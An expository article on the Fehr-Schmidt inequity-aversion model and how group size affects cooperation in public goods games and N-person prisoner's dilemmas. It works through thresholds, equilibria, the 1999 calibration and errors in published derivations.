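# Inequity aversion in the Fehr-Schmidt model and cooperation in many-player social dilemmas

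## The model and the two games

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, strong enough that a person will give up some money to make an outcome more equal. Economists use it to explain why people in experiments often depart from pure self-interest. The best-known formal version comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 paper *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which presents a utility function with one penalty for earning less than others and another for earning more. Their model is now a standard tool for studying social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. Whether cooperation gets harder as groups grow is an old question, and the model supports more than one answer.

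### The puzzle

Fehr and Schmidt started from experimental results that seemed to contradict each other. In a public goods experiment, each member of a group decides how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Someone who cares only about money contributes nothing, and after enough rounds most people do the same. Fehr and Schmidt collected twelve sets of results covering 1,042 people and found that 73 percent contributed nothing in the last round, with a range from 54 to 89 percent. They looked at the last round because generosity can no longer pay off in later rounds and because players understand the game better by then.

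The second game adds a stage in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Selfish players would never spend money on this, so the threat should be empty and contributions should stay at zero. But when Fehr and his colleague Simon Gächter had the same people play both versions in groups of four, roughly 80 percent contributed everything in the final round of the version with punishment.

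Bargaining experiments show a similar split. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and a second player, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and responders often reject low offers. But when several proposers compete for a single responder, the responder gets nearly everything and the proposers accept this.

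Fehr and Charness (2024) note in *Social Preferences* that the same individuals behave very selfishly in some experiments and very generously in others. Altruism alone cannot explain this, since an altruist would not destroy a proposer's money by rejecting an offer, and neither can spite alone, since many people give money to a passive stranger without being obliged to. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a person's attitude to someone else's income depends on which of the two has more, and that some people have such concerns while others have none. They kept the usual assumption that everybody acts rationally.

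### The utility function

Take N players with money payoffs x₁ to x_N. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other players. The player's own money comes first. From it the formula subtracts α times the average amount by which others are ahead, and then β times the average amount by which the player is ahead of others. Both averages run over all N − 1 other players, so anyone who is not ahead (or not behind) enters as a zero and still counts in the division. A purely selfish person has α = β = 0.

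Suppose three players earn 10, 6 and 2, and each has α = 1 and β = 0.6. The middle earner is 4 behind the top earner, so her shortfall averaged over the two other players is 4/2 = 2, which lowers her utility by 1 × 2 = 2. She is also 4 ahead of the bottom earner, so her average lead is 2, which lowers her utility by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Her utility is therefore 6 − 2 − 1.2 = 2.8. The top earner's utility is 10 − 0.6 × (4 + 8)/2 = 6.4, and the bottom earner's is 2 − 1 × (8 + 4)/2 = −4.

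In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player's utility rises by β/(N − 1) when someone who has less than the player gains a dollar, and falls by α/(N − 1) when someone who has more gains one. The same preferences can therefore produce both gifts and costly punishment.

### The assumptions behind it

Fehr and Schmidt chose equal payoffs among everyone in the experiment as the benchmark for fairness, reasoning that subjects enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. They acknowledged that this benchmark may not fit other settings. Workers in non-union firms, for instance, seem to compare their pay only with that of others in the same firm.

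The model assumes that **β is no larger than α**, meaning that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. The main support is a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and one other person. Subjects strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and their dislike of earning more was clearly weaker. Fehr and Schmidt liken this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

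The model restricts β to values between 0 and 1. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in question. In a public goods game without punishment, players with a negative β contribute nothing, just as selfish players do. Fehr and Schmidt exclude values of 1 or more as implausible. In a two-player game, a player who is ahead narrows the gap by two dollars when he gives the other player one, so at β = 0.5 he is indifferent between giving the dollar and keeping it. At β = 1 he would be willing to throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap by one. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that a β of 1 or more puts zero or negative weight on a player's own money, so a player who is ahead would do best to give everything away.

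The model sets no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will pay one dollar to reduce the income of the player ahead by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is two dollars when α = 1 and 1.25 dollars when α = 4. Large values of α therefore describe people who punish even when punishment is inefficient, and such behavior is not absurd. In their 1999 calibration, Fehr and Schmidt gave a tenth of the population α = 4.

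Players in the Fehr-Schmidt model compare their own payoff with each other player's separately, and do not compare the others with one another. The middle player in the example dislikes the gap of 4 above her and the gap of 4 below, but the gap of 8 between the other two does not itself bother her. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) compares this model with a rival one by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in which players care only about how they stand relative to the group's average. Her payoff of 6 is exactly that average, so under the rival model she would have no complaint.

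One experiment in that survey helps distinguish the two. Subjects chose between an allocation that gave all three people 575 and one that gave the chooser 600 and the others 900 and 300. The second allocation averages 600, so someone who compares their own payoff only with the average should choose it, but 54 percent preferred 575 for everyone. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, the unequal allocation pays the chooser 25 more but its inequality lowers their utility by 150α + 150β, so anyone whose α and β add up to more than one sixth would reject it.

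Fehr and Schmidt divide the inequity terms by N − 1, which they call necessary to keep the relative impact of inequity aversion independent of the number of players. If everyone else earns 4 more than you, the penalty is 4α in a group of any size. But if only one person earns 4 more and the rest earn the same as you, the penalty is 4α in a pair, α in a group of five and 0.1α in a group of 41. The normalization therefore implies that a lone free rider bothers the other players less as the group grows, a strong psychological claim that experimenters have since tested directly.

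The model is linear, so each extra dollar of inequality lowers a player's utility as much as the one before. This assumption fits poorly with behavior in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The model implies that dictators with β above 0.5 give half and those below give nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent gave something in between. They accept that the data refute the linear version in this game, and note that a penalty that grows faster as the dictator's lead widens would fix the problem.

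### "Envy" and "guilt"

The 1999 paper refers to α and β as aversion to disadvantageous and advantageous inequity. Shorter names are common in later work. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) calls them the "envy" and "guilt" parameters, keeping the quotation marks. This caution is sensible because α matters only when a person is behind, whereas a spiteful person in the ordinary sense resents other people's gains whatever his own position.

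"Guilt" is the more misleading of the two, because economists also use it for something else. In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) model guilt as the discomfort of letting another player down by leaving them with less than they expected. Suppose you earn 10 and I earn 2, as I expected. You have not let me down, but β still lowers your utility. If instead we both earn 6 and I had expected 8, you may feel guilty in their sense, but β has no effect on your utility. Their theory depends on players' beliefs, while the Fehr-Schmidt function depends only on payoffs. Here "guilt" always means β, the weight on being ahead.

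### The linear public goods game

Each of N players starts with an endowment y and contributes some amount gᵢ between 0 and y. Player i earns

xᵢ = y − gᵢ + γ · (g₁ + … + g_N), with 1/N < γ < 1

The marginal return γ is the amount each player, including the contributor, receives from one contributed unit. A contributor gets back less than she put in because γ is below 1, but the group as a whole gets back more because γ is above 1/N.

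Suppose four players have 10 units each and γ = 0.5. If all contribute everything, each earns 0.5 × 40 = 20. If one player keeps his 10 units while the other three contribute everything, he earns 10 + 15 = 25 and they earn 15 each. If nobody contributes, each earns 10. Each unit a player contributes lowers his own payoff by 1 − γ, here half a unit, whatever the others do, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

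### The N-person prisoner's dilemma

*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) uses a version in which each player either cooperates or defects. A cooperator pays a cost c and creates a larger benefit b, which the other N − 1 players share equally. If K of the others cooperate, a player earns bK/(N − 1) by defecting and bK/(N − 1) − c by cooperating.

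With b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, each player earns 20 cents if everyone cooperates, whether in a pair or in a group of eleven. A lone defector earns 30 cents. A player's choice doesn't affect what they receive from others, so defecting always saves them c, and a selfish player defects.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. When players are selfish, both games have exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates, even though everyone would earn more if all cooperated. As *Translucent Players* (2016) describes it, the Fehr-Schmidt model assumes that people play a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which they care about equity as well as money. Cooperation can then be a best reply for players whose β is high enough, provided they expect others to cooperate too.

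### What stays fixed when the group grows

If each player in the public goods game can contribute only one unit or nothing, a contributor loses 1 − γ after getting her own share back, and each of the others gains γ. For a given number of players, this is identical to an N-person prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 − γ and b = γ(N − 1). Changing the number of players affects the two games differently, because experimenters usually hold γ constant in the public goods game, which makes b grow with each added player, and hold b constant in the prisoner's dilemma.

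The question of whether group size matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what stays fixed as the group grows. The total value of one contributed unit, often called the multiplier, equals γ × N. Shank, Kashima and colleagues, in *Dilemma of Dilemmas* (2015), point out that either the multiplier or γ can stay the same as N rises, but not both, and they attribute much of the disagreement among earlier experiments to unstated choices between the two. In one of their two-player conditions, the multiplier is 1.6, so γ is 0.8. With five players, keeping γ at 0.8 raises the multiplier to 4, while keeping the multiplier at 1.6 lowers γ to 0.32.

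The table shows what happens to one contributed unit in each of these cases. The last row adds a five-player prisoner's dilemma with the same b and c as the original pair.

| Game | Net cost to the contributor | Gain to each other player | Gain to all others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, γ = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five players, same return per player | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Five players, same multiplier | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
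| Five players, same b and c | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With an endowment of 100 points, each player earns 400 points under full cooperation in the second row and 160 in all the others. So when the return per player is fixed, members of a larger group each earn much more if everyone cooperates. The last two rows both hold a total benefit fixed, but the net cost of cooperating rises only in the public goods game. It more than triples there because the contributor's own share shrinks as more people divide the pot. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma receive no share of the benefit they create, so their cost doesn't depend on group size.

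The realistic case depends on the good. A flood siren is worth about as much to each of forty households as to each of four, which is the fixed-return case, but a catch of fish has to be divided. Barcelo and Capraro trace the traditional pessimism about large groups to the assumption that individual gains must fall as group size rises, which does not hold for goods like the siren.

If the multiplier is fixed, group size can change what kind of game people are playing. A selfish player gains by contributing when the multiplier is larger than the number of players, and loses when it is smaller. With a multiplier of 4, three selfish players would all contribute, since each gets back 1.33 for every unit put in, but five would contribute nothing. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) concludes that, when players learn from their own payoffs, cooperation in large groups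 requires multipliers that grow with group size N.

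## What the model predicts for one player

A player with a high enough β will contribute to a public good even when a selfish player would not, because keeping the money would put her ahead of people who gave theirs. The minimum β depends on the game, and the easiest case is when a player is certain that everyone else will cooperate.

### When everyone else cooperates

Take the public goods game first, with each of the other N − 1 players contributing their whole endowment y. If the last player contributes as well, everyone earns γNy. Nobody is ahead or behind, so her utility is just her money:

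U(contribute) = γNy

If she keeps her endowment, she earns y + γ(N − 1)y and each of the others earns γ(N − 1)y. She is ahead of every one of them by exactly y, so her average lead is y and it costs her βy:

U(keep) = y + γ(N − 1)y − βy

Contributing is at least as good as keeping when γNy ≥ y + γ(N − 1)y − βy, which reduces to

**β ≥ 1 − γ**

The result does not depend on N, for two reasons. First, she receives γ(N − 1)y from the others' contributions whatever she does, so that term appears on both sides and cancels. Second, her lead over each of the others is y, so her average lead is also y in a group of any size.

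Suppose γ = 0.5, each player has an endowment of 10 cents, and everyone else contributes. In a group of four, a player gets a utility of 20 from contributing and 25 − 10β from keeping her endowment. In a group of forty, she gets 200 from contributing and 205 − 10β from keeping. The two choices give her equal utility at β = 0.5 in both groups. Full cooperation earns each member of the larger group ten times as much, but a player decides based on what her own contribution returns to her, which is 5 cents in either group.

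The result depends on the division by N − 1 in the utility function. If the model added up the player's leads over the others instead of averaging them, the threshold would be (1 − γ)/(N − 1). At γ = 0.5 that is 0.17 with four players and 0.013 with forty, so almost anyone who felt even slight guilt about being ahead would contribute in the large group.

The same threshold applies when the others contribute only part of their endowments. Suppose they all give some amount g. Each unit she holds back below g earns her 1 − γ in money but brings a utility loss of β from being ahead of the others. Each unit she gives beyond g loses her 1 − γ in money and a further α in utility from being behind them. She therefore matches the others exactly if β is above 1 − γ and gives nothing if β is below it. Fehr and Schmidt prove that contributing nothing is a dominant strategy for a player below the threshold,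 meaning that it is best whatever the others do. A contributed dollar returns γ dollars to her, and the reduction in inequality is worth at most another β, so the total is less than the dollar she gave up.

In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with N − 1 cooperators earns b − c, as they all do. If she defects she earns b. Each of the others then receives a share from only N − 2 cooperators and still pays the cost, ending up with b(N − 2)/(N − 1) − c. Her lead over each of them is the difference, c + b/(N − 1), so

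U(defect) = b − β · [c + b/(N − 1)]

and she prefers to cooperate when

**β ≥ c / [c + b/(N − 1)]**

Here the threshold for β depends on N. With b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, a defector in a pair ends up 40 cents ahead of a partner who cooperates, so the threshold is 10/40 = 0.25. In a group of eleven, she withholds 3 cents from each of the others and ends up 13 cents ahead of each, so the threshold is 10/13 = 0.77. As N grows, her lead shrinks towards the 10 cents she saved and the threshold rises towards 1, but the model requires β to be below 1.

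In both games the threshold is k/(k + h), where k is the net amount a player loses by cooperating and h is the amount each other player gains. This is because cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by k and removes a lead of k + h over everybody else. Group size can therefore affect the threshold only by changing k or h. In the public goods game, k is 1 − γ and h is γ, so they always add up to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, k is fixed at c and h is b/(N − 1), which gets smaller with every added player.

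If the multiplier r stays fixed in the public goods game, then γ = r/N and the threshold becomes 1 − r/N, which also rises towards 1 as N grows. The table shows three ways of enlarging a single two-player game. A pair with b = 30 and c = 10 plays the same game as a pair who can each contribute 40 cents at γ = 0.75, where the multiplier is 1.5.

| Players | Public goods game, γ = 0.75 | Public goods game, multiplier 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma, b = 30, c = 10 |
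|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 41 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The effect has the same direction in the prisoner's dilemma and in the public goods game with a fixed multiplier, and Barcelo and Capraro call the two games essentially equivalent. But the threshold rises faster in the public goods game, where the net cost of contributing also rises.

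Both conditions can be turned round to give the largest group in which a particular player would cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma it is the largest whole number N that satisfies

N ≤ 1 + (b/c) · β/(1 − β)

A player with β = 0.6, the highest value in the 1999 calibration, would cooperate in groups of up to five when b is three times c, and in groups of up to sixteen when b is ten times c. With β = 0.9 and b three times c, the limit would be 28. In the public goods game with a fixed multiplier, the limit on group size is r/(1 − β), so at r = 1.5 the player with β = 0.6 stops contributing when a fourth person joins.

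Barcelo and Capraro also ask how fast the multiplier r must grow with N to keep larger groups from being less cooperative. The Fehr-Schmidt threshold stays constant exactly when r grows in proportion to N, which holds γ constant. If r grows more slowly, the threshold rises. For example, if r grows with the square root of N, from 1.5 in a pair to 3 in a group of eight, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.625. Faster growth would lower the threshold, but γ would soon reach 1, at which point contributing pays for itself and there is no dilemma.

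For some goods, the total benefit per unit contributed stops growing once the group reaches a certain size. Barcelo and Capraro represent this with a multiplier that grows in proportion to N up to that size and then stays constant. If γ is 0.75 for groups of up to ten players and the multiplier stays at 7.5 for larger groups, the Fehr-Schmidt threshold is 0.25 for groups of up to ten and 0.625 for a group of twenty.

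### Barcelo and Capraro's two propositions

Barcelo and Capraro state these results for a population of players, each with their own α and β. They look at the percentage who would rather cooperate than defect when everyone else in the group cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this percentage decreases with N for fixed b and c (Proposition 1). In the public goods game, it is independent of N for fixed γ (Proposition 2). These are the usual forms of the model's "negative effect" and "no effect" predictions.

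"Decreasing" in Proposition 1 has to include cases where the percentage stays the same. Going from two players to eleven with b = 30 and c = 10 changes the preference only of people whose β lies between 0.25 and 0.77. If half the population were selfish and the other half had β = 0.9, the percentage would be 50 in both groups. In the 1999 calibration, where nobody has a β above 0.6, it would fall to zero. Under the proposition, the percentage can't be higher in the larger group for any distribution of β, but how much it falls, if at all, depends on that distribution.

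Both propositions also assume that the player expects everyone else to cooperate, which is the belief most favorable to cooperation. Someone who meets their conditions may still defect in an experiment because she doubts the other players. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of people who would cooperate under the model, and two groups with the same upper limit could behave differently.

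### Errors in two published derivations

Two of the papers that derive these thresholds contain algebra mistakes. The mistakes don't reverse any prediction about group size, but the printed formulas give wrong numbers.

The first is in the supplement to the December 2014 preprint of Barcelo and Capraro, in the proof of Proposition 1. The proof begins correctly, with a defector's utility of b − β[b − b(N − 2)/(N − 1) + c]. Multiplying out the bracket gives

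b − βb/(N − 1) − βc

but the supplement has βc/(N − 1) as the last term. That treats the cost the defector saved as if it were spread over the other players. In fact she is ahead of each of them by the whole of c, and the average of N − 1 identical amounts is that same amount.

The mistaken line would imply a threshold of c(N − 1)/(b + c). With b = 30 and c = 10, this gives the correct value of 0.25 for two players, but 0.5 instead of 0.4 for three, 1 instead of 0.57 for five, and 2.5 instead of 0.77 for eleven. Since β must be below 1, no one would cooperate in a group of five or more with this threshold, however strong their guilt.

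Proposition 1 still holds, because the correct threshold also rises with every added player. According to the supplement's accompanying remark, any given player will prefer to defect once N is large enough. With the correct term, this holds only for β below 1, not for every β as it does with the mistaken term. Fehr and Schmidt impose this restriction on β, but Barcelo and Capraro leave it out when they describe the model. A player with β of 1 or more would keep cooperating in a group of any size. The supplement's proof of Proposition 2 is correct and yields 1 − γ. The version in *Scientific Reports* (January 2015) has both propositions in the same words, with the proofs in a separate file.

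The second mistake is in *Translucent Players*, which derives the public goods threshold to compare the Fehr-Schmidt model with its own theory. It considers a group in which everyone contributes x and one player cuts her contribution to x′. It then gives her a guilt penalty of βρ(x − x′), where ρ is its symbol for the marginal return γ. The ρ doesn't belong there, because the pot pays every player the same amount and so doesn't affect the gap between any two of them. Her lead is the x − x′ that she kept. With the extra ρ, the threshold is (1 − ρ)/ρ instead of the correct 1 − ρ.

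This error matters more in practice, because the mistaken threshold is always too high and the gap is widest where γ is low:

| Marginal return γ | Correct threshold, 1 − γ | Threshold with the extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

When γ is 0.5 or less, the mistaken formula implies that no player with an admissible β contributes. Fehr and Schmidt note that almost all the public goods experiments they collected fall in that range, so with this formula their model would predict universal free riding in nearly all of them. *Translucent Players* adds that a player whose β is below its threshold contributes nothing in any equilibrium. This is true if β is below 1 − γ, but at γ = 0.5 a player with β = 0.6 would contribute if the rest of the group did.

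The paper's point about group size still holds, because neither version of the threshold contains N. The mistake appears in both the 2014 full version of *Translucent Players* and the 2015 conference version.

### When only some of the others cooperate

Few participants in an experiment can be sure that everyone else will cooperate. Suppose a player expects a share p of the others to cooperate and the rest to free ride. Envy now affects her choice, because she earns less than the free riders if she cooperates.

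In the public goods game, let each player either contribute one unit or keep it. If she contributes, she ends up level with the other contributors and one unit behind each free rider. Her average shortfall is 1 − p, which costs her α(1 − p). If she keeps her unit, she is level with the free riders and one unit ahead of each contributor, which costs her βp. Contributing also costs her 1 − γ in money. Putting these together,

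gain from contributing = γ − 1 + βp − α(1 − p)

In the prisoner's dilemma the same comparisons apply, except that the gap between a cooperator and a defector is c + b/(N − 1) instead of one unit:

gain from cooperating = −c + [c + b/(N − 1)] · [βp − α(1 − p)]

At p = 1 both expressions give back the thresholds derived above. For lower values of p, the player cooperates if βp − α(1 − p) is at least as large as her game's cooperation threshold. Writing T for that threshold, the smallest share of cooperators that will satisfy her is

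p = (T + α)/(α + β)

A player with α = 1 and β = 0.6, one of the types in the 1999 calibration, contributes in the public goods game with γ = 0.75 if she expects at least 78 percent of the others to contribute, whatever the size of the group. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 30 and c = 10, she also needs 78 percent in a pair, where p is the probability that the other person cooperates. She needs 88 percent in a group of three and 98 percent in a group of five. In a group of six, no expectation is high enough to make her cooperate. For a more envious player with α = 4 and the same β, the 78 percent threshold rises to 92 percent.

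N drops out of the public goods condition because the model averages inequity over the other players and utility is linear in that average. Because of the averaging, only the proportion of free riders matters, so ten free riders among forty others bother her as much as one among four. When she is uncertain what the others will do, linearity means that only the expected proportion matters. If she thinks each of them has an 80 percent chance of contributing, then in a pair she will meet either a contributor or a free rider, while in a group of forty-one the share of contributors will almost certainly be close to 80 percent. The outcome is much less variable in the large group, but her expected envy from contributing is 0.2α in both. A player whose discomfort rose faster than the share of free riders would prefer the large group, so N would matter for her even with p held fixed.

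*Translucent Players* relies on the same property for money payoffs. When these are linear in the number of cooperators, a player only needs to know the expected number. The property also holds here for Fehr-Schmidt utility, even though that utility has a kink at equality, where envy gives way to guilt. It holds because each player has only two options. A contributor is never ahead of anyone and a free rider is never behind anyone, so no comparison crosses the kink.

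Averaging and linearity work just as well in the prisoner's dilemma, but the prediction still depends on N, for a different reason. In a larger group, the benefit is split among more people, so each of them gets less from any one cooperator. Being exploited also hurts less. With b = 30 and c = 10, a cooperator falls 40 cents behind a defector in a pair, but only 13 cents behind each defector in a group of eleven. Cooperating is still harder in the larger group, because a player cooperates only when her guilt exceeds her envy by enough to cover c. The smaller gap reduces both feelings in proportion, so the difference between them shrinks while c stays the same.

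Allowing contributions of any size doesn't bring N back into the public goods game. Raising her contribution by one unit costs a player 1 − γ in money, relieves her guilt towards everyone who is giving more than she is, and adds to her envy of everyone else. She keeps raising it as long as

β · (share of others giving more) − α · (share giving the same or less) ≥ 1 − γ

The player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 at γ = 0.75 therefore contributes at a low percentile of the others' contributions. Among twenty others who all give different amounts, she matches the fifth-lowest contribution, and among forty she matches the ninth-lowest. Her choice depends on how the others' contributions are distributed, regardless of how many others there are.

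The analysis so far holds p constant as the group grows. *Translucent Players* concludes that the Fehr-Schmidt model makes no clear prediction about group size in the public goods game, whereas Barcelo and Capraro conclude that it predicts no effect. Each is partly right, because the belief condition makes the prediction depend on the share of cooperators people expect. If they expect the same share in small and large groups, the model predicts no effect. If they expect a larger share in one of the two, it predicts more cooperation there, but it does not explain why their expectations differ.

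The prediction also depends on whether the player expects a fixed share or a fixed number of free riders. Suppose the same player, again at γ = 0.75, is sure that exactly one of the others will free ride, whatever the group size. In a group of five, that is a quarter of the others, more than the 22 percent she will tolerate, so she keeps her money. In a group of six, it is a fifth, so she contributes. Expecting a fixed number of free riders therefore produces a positive group-size effect in a game where expecting a fixed share produces none. This effect doesn't occur in the prisoner's dilemma with b = 30 and c = 10, where she won't cooperate if she expects even one free rider, however large the group.

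Fehr and Schmidt derive the same public goods condition by asking how many known free riders a contributor can tolerate when all the other players match her contribution. The largest tolerable share is (γ + β − 1)/(α + β). Because α is at least as large as β and β is below 1, this share is always less than γ/2. At γ = 0.5, no player in the model contributes if a quarter of the others are free riders, however high her own β. The corresponding limit in the prisoner's dilemma is half of 1 − T. With b = 30 and c = 10, it falls from 37.5 percent in a pair to 11.5 percent in a group of eleven, where a cooperator could tolerate at most one free rider among the ten others.

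## What the model predicts for groups of mixed types

A conditional cooperator tolerates only a limited share of free riders. The number she faces depends on who else is in the group and what they choose to do, which depends on what they expect her to do. The model's prediction for a whole group is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt derive these equilibria for the public goods game in their Proposition 4, assuming that group members know each other's preferences.

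### Proposition 4

Let k be the number of players for whom γ + β is below 1. The proposition has three parts:

1. These k players contribute nothing, whatever the others do.
2. If k/(N − 1) is greater than γ/2, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.
3. If k/(N − 1) is less than (γ + β − 1)/(α + β) for every player with γ + β above 1, there are other equilibria. In these, the k free riders give nothing and everyone else gives the same amount g, which can be anything up to the full endowment.

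The first part restates the single-player threshold. The third part uses the tolerance derived earlier, which is the largest share of free riders a contributor will accept when everyone else matches her contribution. If the share of free riders in the group, with k of them, is within every conditional cooperator's tolerance, no conditional cooperator gains by giving more or less than g.

The second part follows from considering the player who makes the smallest positive contribution. She earns less than every player who gives nothing, and no player in the model will contribute if the share of free riders is γ/2 or higher. If k alone exceeds that share, she would rather give nothing, so there can't be a smallest positive contribution, which means everyone gives nothing.

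Envy makes cooperation fragile because α is in the denominator of the tolerance, so more envious players tolerate fewer free riders. At γ = 0.75 and β = 0.6, a player with α = 1 tolerates up to 21.9 percent free riders among the others, and a player with α = 4 only 7.6 percent. In a group of eleven at this γ, with one free rider, one player with α = 4 and nine with α = 1, the free rider is 10 percent of the others, so the player with α = 4 stops contributing. The other nine now face two people who give nothing, or 20 percent, and can keep contributing. But if the group had two players with α = 4, both would stop, the rest would face 30 percent, and all contributions would collapse, even though ten of the eleven members have enough guilt to contribute alongside full cooperators.

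The case with nine remaining contributors also shows that the condition in the third part is sufficient but not necessary. When one conditional cooperator can't tolerate the free riders, the others may still sustain contributions without her.

### More than one equilibrium

Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium in every group, including one in which every player has a high β. If nobody else gives, a player who contributes a dollar loses 1 − γ and ends up a dollar behind each of the others. Guilt gives her no reason to contribute, because she isn't ahead of anyone.

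Whenever the model allows cooperation, it also allows zero contributions and every level in between. For example, four players with β = 0.6 at γ = 0.5 could each give 10 units, 3 units or nothing, and none of them would want to change their contribution alone.

Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey illustrates this with a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting against a cooperator gives a utility of 3 − 3β, so a player with β above one third prefers to cooperate if the other does. Cooperating against a defector gives −3α, which is less than the 1 from defecting as well. For two such players, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each prefers to do what the other does.

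Players' beliefs about each other therefore play a large role. The survey cites an experiment in which more people cooperated when the experimenters called the game a "community game" than when they called it a "Wall Street game". The name doesn't change the payoffs, but it may well change what players expect from each other. The survey explains the effect of communication similarly, saying that people who can talk can settle on the better equilibrium. Both explanations are plausible, but they also show that preferences alone determine little about whether players cooperate.

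The dependence on others' choices comes specifically from inequity aversion. In the linear games considered here, a pure altruist, who values other players' money at some fraction of her own, gains or loses the same amount of utility by contributing, whatever the others do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows that altruists in a two-player prisoner's dilemma can also have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, but only if cooperating with a defector costs more than cooperating with a cooperator. The two costs are equal in the games here.

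A single selfish player can remove the cooperative equilibrium. If one of the two players in the survey's example is known to be selfish, he will defect, so the other player defects too. But if the selfish player has to move first and the other sees his choice, he cooperates, because he knows that she will match his choice and that mutual cooperation gives him 2 while mutual defection gives him 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

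Group size therefore affects whether contributions are possible, but the model alone does not predict whether they will happen. The percentages below are the chances that a randomly drawn group could sustain contributions.

### The 1999 calibration

To calculate such chances, one needs to know how common each type of player is. Fehr and Schmidt took their distribution of types from the ultimatum game. A responder offered a share s below one half earns s and falls 1 − 2s behind the proposer, so she accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α). One can therefore infer her α from the lowest offer she accepts. Proposers with more guilt find generous offers more attractive, so their offers give some information about β. A proposer who faces this distribution of responders does best to offer half if his β is above 0.5, four ninths if it is between 0.235 and 0.5, and a third if it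 is lower.

| Share of people | α | Lowest offer accepted | β | Best offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | any | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

The ultimatum data give the distributions of α and β separately. The pairing of α with β in the table is an additional assumption. Fehr and Schmidt use it to calculate the effects of punishment and describe it as not fully realistic. The numbers have been controversial, but they show clearly what the model implies about group size.

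At γ = 0.5 a player needs a β of at least 0.5 to contribute, so 60 percent of people are free riders. In small groups, one free rider is enough to rule out contributions. The chance that a random group has none is 0.4 to the power N:

| Players | Chance of no free rider |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.56% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

In principle, cooperation can survive one free rider if the group is large enough. A contributor with α = 1 and β = 0.6 tolerates free riding by up to 0.1/1.6, or 6.25 percent, of the other members, so she accepts one free rider when N exceeds 17. For a contributor with α = 4, N has to exceed 47. But a random group of 18 will have about eleven free riders, and the chance of having at most one is around two in a million. With these numbers, group size has a strongly negative effect on cooperation, even though γ is fixed.

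Under the 1999 calibration, with α and β paired as in the table, a very large group cannot sustain contributions at any γ below 1. Its mix of types is close to that of the population, so about 30 percent of members are selfish and never contribute. Even as γ approaches 1, players with α = 4 tolerate at most 13 percent free riders, so they stop contributing as well, which raises the share of free riders to about 40 percent. The two remaining types tolerate at most 33 and 37.5 percent, so they also stop.

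Fehr and Schmidt used the figure of 2.56 percent to explain why most people in public goods experiments end up contributing nothing. This explanation depends on cooperative equilibria being rare. They acknowledged that the fit is imperfect, since about a quarter of subjects still gave something in the last round, and suggested that random error might account for much of the difference.

*What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?* (Wolff, 2017) tested this more directly. Wolff recruited people who had already taken part in public-good experiments and asked how much they would contribute for every combination of the others' contributions. He used their answers to compute the equilibria of every possible group of participants within each treatment.

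| Treatment | Groups with several equilibria, from people's answers | Groups with several equilibria, 1999 calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, γ = 0.5 | 37.7% | 6.4% |
| Two players, γ = 0.75 | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Two players, γ = 0.67 | 31.3% | 16.0% |

The calibration comes closest for pairs at γ = 0.75, partly by luck. People with β = 0.25 are exactly at the threshold there, and the 49 percent figure counts them as willing to contribute. At a slightly lower γ, they would no longer be willing, and the figure would be 16 percent.

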